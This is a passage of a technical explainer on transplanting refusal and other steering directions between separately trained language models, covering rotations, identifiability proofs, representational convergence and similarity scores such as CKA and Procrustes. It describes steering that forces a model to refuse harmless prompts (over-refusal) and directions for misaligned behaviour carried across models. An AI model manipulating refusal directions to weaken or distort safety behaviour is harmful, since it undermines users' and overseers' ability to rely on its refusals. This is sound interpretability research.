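# When Behaviours Transplanted Between Differently Trained Neural Networks Keep Their Meaning

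## What is a transplanted behaviour, and what would it mean for it to keep its meaning?

A transplanted behaviour is a way of responding that researchers take from one neural network and put into another without training the second network on examples of it. In AI safety, the behaviour is usually refusing harmful requests. The first network is called the source model and the second the target model. Researchers do this partly to save work. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, note that researchers usually build a tool for reading or changing a model's internals inside one model, from labelled examples, and start from scratch with the next. A tool that worked in both models would avoid that repetition, and it would be some evidence that the two networks work alike inside. But almost any large disturbance changes what a network writes, so a change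 in the target's output is only weak evidence that the behaviour has been transferred.

### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network is a stack of layers that turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts its weights, which the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine the output for a given input. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer while the network processes an input, so it changes from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay the same. In a large language model, that list contains several thousand numbers.

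Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. During fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A chat model's tendency to refuse requests comes largely from this stage. Models that descend from the same pretrained weights share a lineage.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes this stream as a state that accumulates updates before a final linear readout. The readout turns the total into a score for every possible next token. Because every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, researchers look there for a behaviour and intervene there to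 change one.

To find refusal in the stream, they run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the last token of each prompt, average within each set and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The result, r, is a direction in activation space. Armstrong and colleagues computed it from 128 prompts of each kind; *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used 450 of each and scaled r to length one. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), such a direction steers well when the differences between individual examples point roughly the same way as their mean. If the differences point in many directions, the mean describes few of them and can mislead.

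A direction can be used to steer a model or to probe it. Steering adds a direction r to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + a·r, where a sets the strength. With the refusal direction and a large enough a, a model refuses even harmless requests. A probe leaves the activation unchanged and uses a direction w to compute a score, w·h, which should be high when the concept is present. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. One reason is that a good probe gives less weight to dimensions along which examples of the same class vary widely, whereas the difference of means ignores that variation.

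Researchers can transplant a behaviour through weights or through activations. To use weights, they take the change that fine-tuning made to the source's weights (a task vector) and add it to the target's. The change is permanent, but the two networks need weights of the same shape in corresponding places. To use activations, they leave the target's weights alone and transfer a direction or a probe with a map, a function fitted on the two models' activations for the same inputs. This can work between models of different sizes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports taking vectors that switch the language of a reply and moving them between Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama with vectors from its 1- and 3-billion-parameter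 relatives, using a map fitted on the models' output vocabularies.

### Why copying the numbers can fail

Suppose a toy model A has only two numbers in its residual stream. Harm lies along (1, 0) and politeness along (0, 1), and the later layers refuse whenever harm exceeds 2. Model B computes the same function in coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, so harm lies along (0, 1) and politeness along (−1, 0). A request with a harm of 0 and a politeness of 1 is therefore (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B.

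Adding three units of A's harm direction in A gives (0, 1) + (3, 0) = (3, 1), so harm is now 3 and A refuses. Copied unchanged into B, the same vector gives (−1, 0) + (3, 0) = (2, 0). In B, harm is the second number, which is still 0, and politeness is the first number with its sign reversed, which has dropped from 1 to −2. A's harm direction therefore means "less polite" in B, and B answers the request. Rotating the vector before adding it fixes this. The rotation that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) converts (3, 0) into (0, 3), so B's state becomes (−1, 3) and B refuses, as A did. A copied probe fails for the same reason. A's harm probe reads the first number, so in B it would flag rude requests and miss polite requests for something dangerous.

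Real transformers have this freedom too. B can hold Qh wherever A holds h, where Q is any rotation. If a layer of A reads the stream through a matrix W, the matching layer of B reads it through WQᵀ. Because QᵀQ is the identity, WQᵀQh = Wh, so both layers receive the same input. If a layer of A writes u, the matching layer of B writes Qu. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, explains that the same Q must be applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the readout. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model rotated in this way, with its normalisation steps adjusted to match, gives identical outputs. Behaviour alone therefore cannot reveal which axis a network uses to represent harm. Training does produce preferred axes in practice, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites work that attributes them to Adam, the usual training algorithm. These axes would make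 raw copying work only if both networks put the same concept on the same axis.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for the effect in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The test used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a dictionary of features and rebuilds them from it. When an autoencoder trained on one copy was applied unchanged to the others, it rebuilt activations in the deeper layers less accurately than guessing the average activation would. With one rotation fitted for each pair of models, it explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. Individual features recovered less well. After the rotation, 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, fired in step across two copies (a correlation above 0.5). So a rotation can restore the overall shape of the activations while leaving it uncertain whether many individual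 features play the same role.

The problem arises earlier when the models have different widths. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the two activations then belong to spaces with different numbers of dimensions, so a direction from one space cannot be used in the other without a map between them.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that carries it, from its content, which is what that state stands for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the distinction to neural networks and observe that researchers use the word "feature" for both. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warned against projecting the properties of one onto the other. Anyone who copies raw numbers between models makes a mistake of this kind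 by assuming that the same numbers must stand for the same thing. In the toy example, copying the numbers unchanged into model B changed the content, and rotating them preserved it.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation is not enough to give an activation its content, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs normally trigger, correlation cannot settle whether the state stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. The refusal direction has the same ambiguity, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in danger, in vocabulary and in whether the model is about to refuse, and a difference of means picks up all three. Landau and Keren look for a state's content partly in what the rest of the system is set up to do with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*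 (2025) also holds that causal role captures content, at least in some cases.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into tests for language models. In the wording of *Representation in large language models* (2025), the activations must bear information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists her third condition, that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property, as when a model mistakes an innocent chemistry question for a dangerous one. A probe can establish that the activations bear the information, but establishing that the system uses it takes an intervention such as steering.

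A vehicle, such as an activation, can affect the model that receives it without carrying over its full content. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) took the activation that one model produced for a question, passed it through a trained map and inserted it into another model as that model generated text. In one of three model pairs, the resulting text was closest to the original question in 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted activation came from an unrelated question. But the activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the vehicle transferred without its meaning. A coarse topic such as "school mathematics" may have transferred with it, but 30 trials and a few anecdotes are too little evidence to tell.

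### A working standard

Experimenters cannot observe content directly, but they can compare effects. A transplant keeps its meaning, in a working sense, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Its effect exceeds that of control directions.
2. Its effect approaches that of the target's own tool.
3. It acts on the right inputs and leaves others alone.
4. Its side effects resemble those of the target's own tool.
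5. It still works on new kinds of input.

A control direction is the same size as the carried one but points somewhere random or deliberately wrong, so it shows what any disturbance of that size would do. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any other (the typical cosine is about 0.016), so it should have little to do with harm. Armstrong and colleagues used a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the target's own, and a random source direction carried through the map. None produced more than 1% of the refusal that the target's own direction produced. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which Syed carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. Syed found that it changed the targets' behaviour, but that control directions changed it about as much. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis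 in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a stricter control, a rotation fitted on wrongly paired words, which has every property of a real map except the right pairing.

For the comparison with the target's own tool, Armstrong and colleagues use a ratio called recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

Here E_0 is the measured behaviour without intervention, E_native its value with the target's own tool and E_carried its value with the transplanted one. Suppose a target refuses 4% of harmless prompts without intervention, 84% when steered with its own refusal direction and 64% when steered with the carried direction. Then R = (64 − 4) / (84 − 4) = 0.75, so the transplant reproduces three quarters of the native effect. R is unstable when the native effect is small. If the target's own direction raised refusal only from 4% to 6%, one extra refusal in a test of 64 prompts would move R by about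 0.78. Armstrong and colleagues therefore leave out targets whose own direction adds fewer than 30 percentage points. R also compares only totals, so two directions that each cause 32 refusals score R = 1 even if they never cause a refusal on the same prompt.

Because of that blind spot, we need a separate test of which inputs trigger the behaviour. Making a model refuse harmless prompts shows that a direction can cause refusal, but as a safety behaviour this is over-refusal. A single direction can have selective effects, because it is added to a different activation on each prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown", each with its own direction, the models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers had varied from sample to sample. On questions where they had kept giving the same wrong answer, the increase was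 2 to 5 points. A faithful transplant of that direction would have to reproduce this difference as well as the average increase.

Steering's side effects vary in both size and pattern. Sadeghi and Becker measure size by how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. They compare all directions at the same shift, though they caution that directions that disturb neutral text equally may not disturb other text equally. The pattern matters because steering toward one word also affects other words; *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* predicts by how much from the overlap between the words' vectors. A large effect is not by itself a good sign. Steering vectors that McCann copied unchanged between Pythia models disturbed the receiving model's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they had disturbed the source model's.

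Testing on new kinds of input is the best available check on Fodor's ambiguity. A direction for violent vocabulary and a direction for harm behave alike on prompts where violent words and harm occur together, but differently on a crime novel or a politely worded request for poison. Passing this test is hard even within one model. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) concludes that steering vectors become unreliable as monitors on data unlike the data that produced them. The target's own tool may also fail on new inputs, and if a transplant fails on the same ones, transplanting did not cause the failure.

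A transplant can meet some of the conditions and miss others. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on ordinary questions, their transplanted refusal directions beat every control but recovered only 54% of the native effect. Recovery rose to 102% when the map was also fitted on unlabelled harmful and harmless prompts. Neither figure measures selectivity, because the test counted only refusals of harmless prompts. Success can also depend on how the transplant is used. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker carried between models kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. The differences of means they carried kept a smaller share of their steering effect in 11 of 12 cases, although only three cases gave a clear result by the criteria they had set in advance. If that tendency holds for harm, a transplanted monitor could work in a target model where the matching steering vector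 works less well.

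## Why might separately trained networks share an internal geometry?

Model B in the toy example differed from model A by a rotation, but stretching or skewing the coordinates would have been just as harmless. Let M be any matrix that has an inverse, and let B hold Mh wherever A holds h. If the next layer of A reads the activation through W, the next layer of B can read it through WM⁻¹, and the two changes cancel:

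WM⁻¹ · Mh = Wh

B's layers also write Mu in place of u, as they wrote Qu for a rotation. The normalisation steps in real transformers may restrict M to rotations. Swapping hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the output unchanged.

Stretching, unlike rotation, changes the angles between concepts. If M doubles the first number and leaves the second alone, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Stretching also means that probes and steering directions need different conversions. A steering direction r becomes Mr. A probe w has to give the same score as before, so it is multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. With this M, a steering direction of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The two conversions agree when M is a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*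 points out that only the product of a reading vector with a change in the activation stays fixed under every such transformation.

Since identical behaviour leaves so much room, any resemblance between two networks has to come from how people build and train them.

### What the training objective fixes

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the last layer of a language model is identifiable up to an invertible linear map. Their proof covers any model that computes its probabilities in this form:

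p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the last-layer activation for the text x, g(y) is the readout's vector for the token y, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that models A and B give the same probabilities for every text. Dividing the probability of one token by that of another removes the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

f_A(x)·[g_A(y₁) − g_A(y₂)] = f_B(x)·[g_B(y₁) − g_B(y₂)]

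If the last layer held a single number, one pair of tokens would be enough to determine how B's activation relates to A's. If the readout values for "Sorry" and "Sure" differ by 2 in A and by −1 in B, an activation of 3 in A gives log-odds of 6, and B needs an activation of −6 to match. B's activation is then −2 times A's on every prompt. When the layer holds d numbers, d pairs of tokens give d such equations. Stacking the readout differences as the columns of matrices L_A and L_B gives L_Aᵀf_A(x) = L_Bᵀf_B(x). Hence f_B(x) = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹L_Aᵀf_A(x), so the single matrix (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹L_Aᵀ converts A's last layer into B's for all inputs.

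The last step works only if L_A and L_B have inverses. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. The model must choose among at least d + 1 tokens, and their vectors must differ in d independent ways. Language models meet this condition easily. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and activations in its smallest version have 768 numbers. The other assumption, that the two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, never holds for separately trained models. The proof also covers only the last layer, whereas researchers usually steer refusal from the middle of a network.

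Roeder and colleagues tested how well the result holds in practice by running about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. The last layers were much closer to linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers. In smaller image models, the linear match improved with more data and with wider networks. These trends fit the theorem, although four models from one developer are a favourable case.

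A different training objective can leave less freedom in the geometry. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, in which an encoder learns to give similar activations to two related inputs, such as two captions of one photograph. Spectral contrastive learning, which pulls related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart, fits the same framework. Their main result requires each dimension to have mean zero and variance one, with no correlation between dimensions, which stops the encoder from giving every input the same activation. This requirement rules out stretching an axis but still allows the space to be rotated, so rotation is the remaining freedom.

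According to one theorem, encoders trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if a long list of conditions holds. The world must have a finite number of states, every input must reveal its state completely, both encoders must learn from pairs that relate the same states, and training must reach the optimum. The optimum must also be unique up to rotation, which is true when the encoder has room for k patterns and the k best are all clearly better than the next one.

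Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, challenges the uniqueness condition. If both inputs in every pair show exactly the same state, as the motivating example of two views of one scene suggests, the training pairs never relate one state to another. Any function of the state that meets the variance requirement is then optimal. For example, with three equally likely states and an encoder with one output, one optimal encoder gives the states 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another gives them 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. These outputs are uncorrelated, so a change of sign, the only "rotation" available in one dimension, cannot align them. The theorem still holds if the pairs link different but related states, but someone must then show that the gap exists. Captions also describe only part of a photograph, as Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge,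 so their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

The experiments are still evidence that the choice of pairs matters. With one fitted rotation, a text encoder trained on different captions of the same image picked the right caption out of 1,000 for 24.6% of images. A next-token model trained on the same captions did so for 11.8%. Balestriero and LeCun conclude, as Roeder and colleagues do, that next-token prediction fixes the representation at best up to an invertible linear map.

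### Predicting alike without being organised alike

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly matching representations. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability under the first model. Very unlikely outcomes therefore hardly affect the divergence. The identifiability proof, however, uses the log-ratio between every pair of tokens, including tokens that neither model would ever choose.

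Suppose two image classifiers are both almost certain that a picture shows a dog. The first gives "truck" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, and the second reverses them. This disagreement adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. But the log-ratio of "truck" to "ship" is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other, so the dog picture lies on the truck side of one model's space and on the ship side of the other's.

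Nielsen and colleagues built models on this principle. They arranged the activations in clusters, one for each label, and made a second model by shuffling the clusters together with their readout vectors. Each cluster still pointed toward its own label but had different neighbours. They then lengthened the readout vectors, which made both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average linear correlation between their activations never rose above 0.001.

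Something similar happened when they trained the same image classifier twice, with only two numbers in the last layer so that they could plot it. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The mean linear correlation was only 0.55, although the test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, so two runs can reach nearly the same loss with different layouts. But the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is not small, so the example does not show that trained models with nearly equal probabilities differ this much.

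Nielsen and colleagues also found a measure of closeness that guarantees similar representations. It compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, giving unlikely labels full weight. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their last layers is at most 2dε, where d is the number of values in the last layer. This bound is informative only when it is below 1. For a language model with 4,096 values in its last layer, ε would have to be below about 0.00012. For the two-number classifiers, the limit was 0.25, but they were about 1.55 apart. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer on the measure and had more similar representations, so large models may be more similar than the bound guarantees. Extending these results to earlier layers remains an open problem.

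Two models can make the same predictions but be organised differently inside, and this difference could matter for refusal. After a dangerous request, two chat models may both put nearly all their probability on the same first word of a refusal. That agreement barely constrains how either model ranks the thousands of words it will not use, so it also barely constrains how the model's last layer arranges them.

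### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The theorems allow large differences between networks, but trained networks are often more alike than the theorems require. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and that they converge further as they grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks come to model the world that produces them.

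Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. A representation that serves many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations will work. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best solution. And when many solutions would fit the data, deep networks tend toward the simple ones, which leaves fewer likely outcomes.

They also describe an idealised world in which the convergence is exact. Certain contrastive learners arrange their activations so that the inner product of two observations a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

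log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

This is the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If dogs and leashes appear together in photographs eight times as often as chance would predict, their value in the image model is log 8. If every event produces exactly one image and one piece of text, the words "dog" and "leash" co-occur at the same rate, so their value in the text model is also log 8. When all the inner products agree, the two models' sets of vectors can differ only by a rotation.

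The empirical evidence is weaker than the theoretical argument. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike, and better language models agreed more closely with vision models about which items resemble each other. Agreement was measured as the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Between language and vision models it reached only 0.16 out of 1, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also concede that the exact argument fails when images and text carry different information, and that systems built for one narrow task may not converge at all.

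*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of the trend comes from the way researchers measure it. Wider networks score higher on many similarity measures even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and measured how far the true score exceeded the shuffled ones. For one common measure of overall shape, the correlation between similarity and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall layout.

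That distinction matters for transplants because a direction, such as the one for refusal, runs across the whole space, and a single linear map has to transfer all of it. Every item can have the same neighbours in two spaces even if one space is bent relative to the other. In that case, no single linear map would transfer the direction correctly everywhere.

Comparisons between language models give better evidence than comparisons of language models with vision models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compares 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow found the direction at a given layer that most raises a model's tendency to produce the word, then compared the angles between these directions. Agreement between families, scored with a correction for sample size, reached 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled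 the words. Agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, so further growth may not bring the models closer.

Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that a shared architecture accounts for much of the similarity and that training makes models less alike. Murphy and Brostow found the reverse for their word directions. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the trained readout, agreement dropped from 0.78 to 0.57. The two studies compare different things, but in either case a high score needs to be compared with an untrained baseline.

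Scale may not drive convergence either. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on varied descriptions of the same images. On the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used, it scored 0.184 for alignment with a vision model, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. Even perfect convergence would not settle the question of content. Landau and Keren extend their objection about horses and dogs to the convergence hypothesis, because the similarity measures behind it rest on covariance.

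### Shared geometry in token embeddings

Common structure is easiest to look for in the vocabulary. A language model has an embedding for each token it reads and an unembedding for each token it can write, so models with the same tokenizer can be compared token by token. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* does this within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Lee and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated these values across models. The method works for models of different widths because cosines can be compared regardless of the number of dimensions.

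Most pairs of models within a family correlated highly, but the Gemma 2 models showed low similarity. The larger Llama models, which use separate vectors for reading and writing, also differed, matching the others only in their writing vectors. A second test rebuilt each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and most tokens had very similar weights in different models.

For the Llama steering transfers mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map on the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction, by measuring how likely the target model was to pick the answer that displayed the behaviour. In most cases, the transferred vector changed that likelihood in much the same way as the target's own vector. In GPT-2, transferred vectors also reduced toxic text on 1,199 prompts,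 usually by about as much as the target's own vectors did.

A map fitted on vocabulary can transfer a behaviour between networks because layers add their results to the residual stream. Adding a token's unembedding at an earlier layer can still raise that token's score at the end, and steering vectors often lie close to the unembeddings of related words. For example, the negative of the vector for short-sighted choices lay near "wait" and "delay". This explanation fits behaviours expressed in particular words, but it gives less reason to expect transfer to work for a behaviour that depends on an earlier judgement about the request.

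The refusal result also covers less than the word "refusal" suggests. The paper's sample question is "Is there a God?", and the refusing answer states that the model has no personal beliefs, which is quite different from declining to help with a poison. The comparison was with the target's own vector and with no steering, not with control directions. Each pair of models also came from one developer and probably shared much of their training data. Across model families, Murphy and Brostow measured an agreement of 0.64 between unembeddings. They also found that when they steered toward unseen words, a rotation fitted on 6,000 words recovered 92% of what the best linear map achieved. That is good evidence for ordinary vocabulary, which is what they tested.

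### Concepts from pretraining and behaviours from fine-tuning

A concept such as danger appears throughout pretraining text and helps predict many words. Training on similar text pushes two models to represent it, and similar architectures may lead them to do so in similar ways. A linear map could therefore plausibly match one model's representation of the concept to the other's well, although no theorem guarantees this in the middle layers.

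These arguments give much weaker support for a shared geometry of refusal. Developers add a refusal policy late, from a comparatively small set of examples. Many solutions can fit so few examples, so the argument that many tasks leave few solutions counts against a shared geometry here. Facts about the world don't determine the policy either. Two models can learn the same things about poisons from text while their developers disagree about which questions to answer. The models then give different probabilities on those questions, so even the identifiability theorem no longer applies.

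A close match between two models' token embeddings reveals little about what fine-tuning did to either model. In the embedding study, the token geometry of each Llama base model and its instruction-tuned version had a correlation close to 1, even though fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models also represent their inputs alike but diverge in how they reason from them. For example, two chat models might represent "this request concerns poison" in corresponding ways but connect it to refusal through different later layers. A probe for the topic could then work in both models, while a direction taken from the source model's decision to refuse might have little effect in the target.

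## What do similarity scores measure, and do they predict a working transfer?

Comparing two models' activations takes much less work than attempting a transplant, so a score that predicted which pairs would work would be useful. The idea of comparing networks by the distances within each one's activation space grew out of a dispute in philosophy. Some philosophers held that a network captures meaning by placing similar things close together in that space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two networks can differ in their number of units and in their connections, so nobody could tell whether a dimension of one means the same as a dimension of the other. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that nobody has to match the dimensions, because two networks represent a set of inputs in the same way if the inputs lie at the same relative distances in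 both.

To measure this, they computed the distance between every pair of activations in each network and correlated the two lists of distances. They tested this on small networks that sorted colour samples into five categories, using four different encodings of the samples. Networks that shared an encoding but started from different random weights correlated above 0.87. Networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 for three of the four encodings. Those three encodings were themselves correlated at about 0.6 or more, so some of the networks' agreement may have come from the inputs.

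Neuroscientists call this kind of comparison representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that it can lead to wrong conclusions about how the compared systems work. For example, if harm and violent words always occur together in the test prompts, a network that tracks harm could score as similar to one that tracks violent words.

### Three scores

To compute today's similarity scores, researchers run the same n inputs through both models. The matrix X holds the source's activations and Y holds the target's, with one column per input and each row's mean subtracted. The norm ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X.

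Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

CKA = ‖YXᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

CKA compares two models using a table for each one, which lists the dot products between the model's representations of every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1.

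Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation Q (reflections count too) that brings the source's activations as close as possible to the target's, which means minimising ‖Y − QX‖². Expanding the square gives

‖Y − QX‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·tr(QᵀYXᵀ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(VᵀQᵀUΣ). Because VᵀQᵀU is itself a rotation, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when VᵀQᵀU is the identity. That gives

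Q = UVᵀ, with residual ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·(sum of the singular values)

If researchers scale X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the residual lies between 0 (a perfect match) and 2. If the models have different widths, researchers can pad the narrower matrix with zeros. Unlike CKA, this procedure also produces a map, Q, which can carry a steering direction from source to target.

Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common. This measure depends only on the order of distances.

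| Change to one model's coordinates | CKA | Procrustes residual | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding one vector to every activation | Same | Same | Same |
| Scaling everything equally | Same | Same, if X and Y are first scaled to size 1 | Same |
| Stretching one axis | Changes | Changes | Changes if neighbours change |
| Bending that keeps every input's neighbours | Usually changes | Usually changes | Same |

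Stretching some of a layer's coordinates need not change what a network computes, yet CKA and Procrustes count it as a difference. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and the target's copy stretches one of them a hundredfold. CKA drops to about 0.1, although a linear map could convert one layer into the other exactly.

Kornblith and colleagues accepted this limitation because they proved that a score that stays the same under every invertible linear map gives the same value to all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Such a score would be useless for a layer of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 prompts. They also argued that the scale of a direction carries information, since networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large components.

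### How one large coordinate can decide the score

Consider two models with two coordinates each. One coordinate reacts strongly to input 1 and to nothing else, and the other carries harm:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 0) | (100, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | (0, −5) | (0, −1) |

The harm coordinates have nothing to do with each other: (4)(−2) + (1)(3) + (−5)(−1) = 0, so their correlation is zero. After subtracting the means, the large coordinate has a sum of squares of 7,500 in both models, while harm has 42 in A and 14 in B. Therefore

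CKA = 7,500² / (√(7,500² + 42²) · √(7,500² + 14²)) ≈ 0.99998

The Procrustes residual is also close to perfect, at 0.007 on the scale from 0 to 2. But the singular value for harm is zero, so a rotation that sends A's harm direction to B's harm direction fits just as well as one that sends it to the exact opposite. A steering vector transferred by the best-fitting rotation could therefore make B treat a request as either more or less harmful.

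Neighbour overlap gives the opposite result. In A, the nearest neighbours of inputs 2, 3 and 4 are inputs 3, 2 and 3, respectively. In B, they are inputs 4, 4 and 2. Input 1's nearest neighbour also differs between the models, so the overlap is zero. Without input 1, CKA would be zero as well.

The large coordinate can also lower CKA. If B's value of 100 falls on input 2 instead of input 1, CKA drops to about 0.11, although neither model's harm coordinate has changed. In both cases, CKA depends mostly on whether the two large values fall on the same input.

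Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed that this happens in trained networks. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components (the independent directions along which activations vary), starting with the smallest. They measured how much they could delete before a score showed a bigger difference than it did between two BERTs trained from different random starts. With CKA, they could delete 97% of the components. By then, a probe for positive and negative film reviews had dropped from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes reached the same threshold after about 85%, when the probe was at 70%. CKA is less sensitive to these deletions because, as in the toy example, it squares each component's variance, so components with little variance hardly count,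 even if a probe depends on them.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores track behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Among 100 BERTs that shared their pretraining and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the rank correlation between a model's Procrustes distance from the best model and its shortfall in accuracy was 0.55. For CKA, it was 0.46. In a second test, where the models also had different pretraining seeds, the Procrustes correlation fell to 0.24 on questions about antonyms and 0.07 on questions about numbers. These are small models that predate chat assistants, and accuracies varied less in the second test, which leaves less to predict. Still, a transplant between separately pretrained models resembles the second test more than the first.

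### What unrelated models score

The inflation that Gröger and colleagues found in wide networks can be large even without an outlying coordinate. When the activations are very wide and the inputs are limited, many accidental correlations appear, and CKA adds up their squares. For two independent sets of random activations with d numbers per input and n inputs, the expected CKA is roughly d / (n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 numbers and 1,024 inputs. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but its size is hard to guess. Neighbour overlap, by contrast, has a chance level of k / (n − 1) for k neighbours at any width.

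Their shuffling correction turns on a threshold τ, the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

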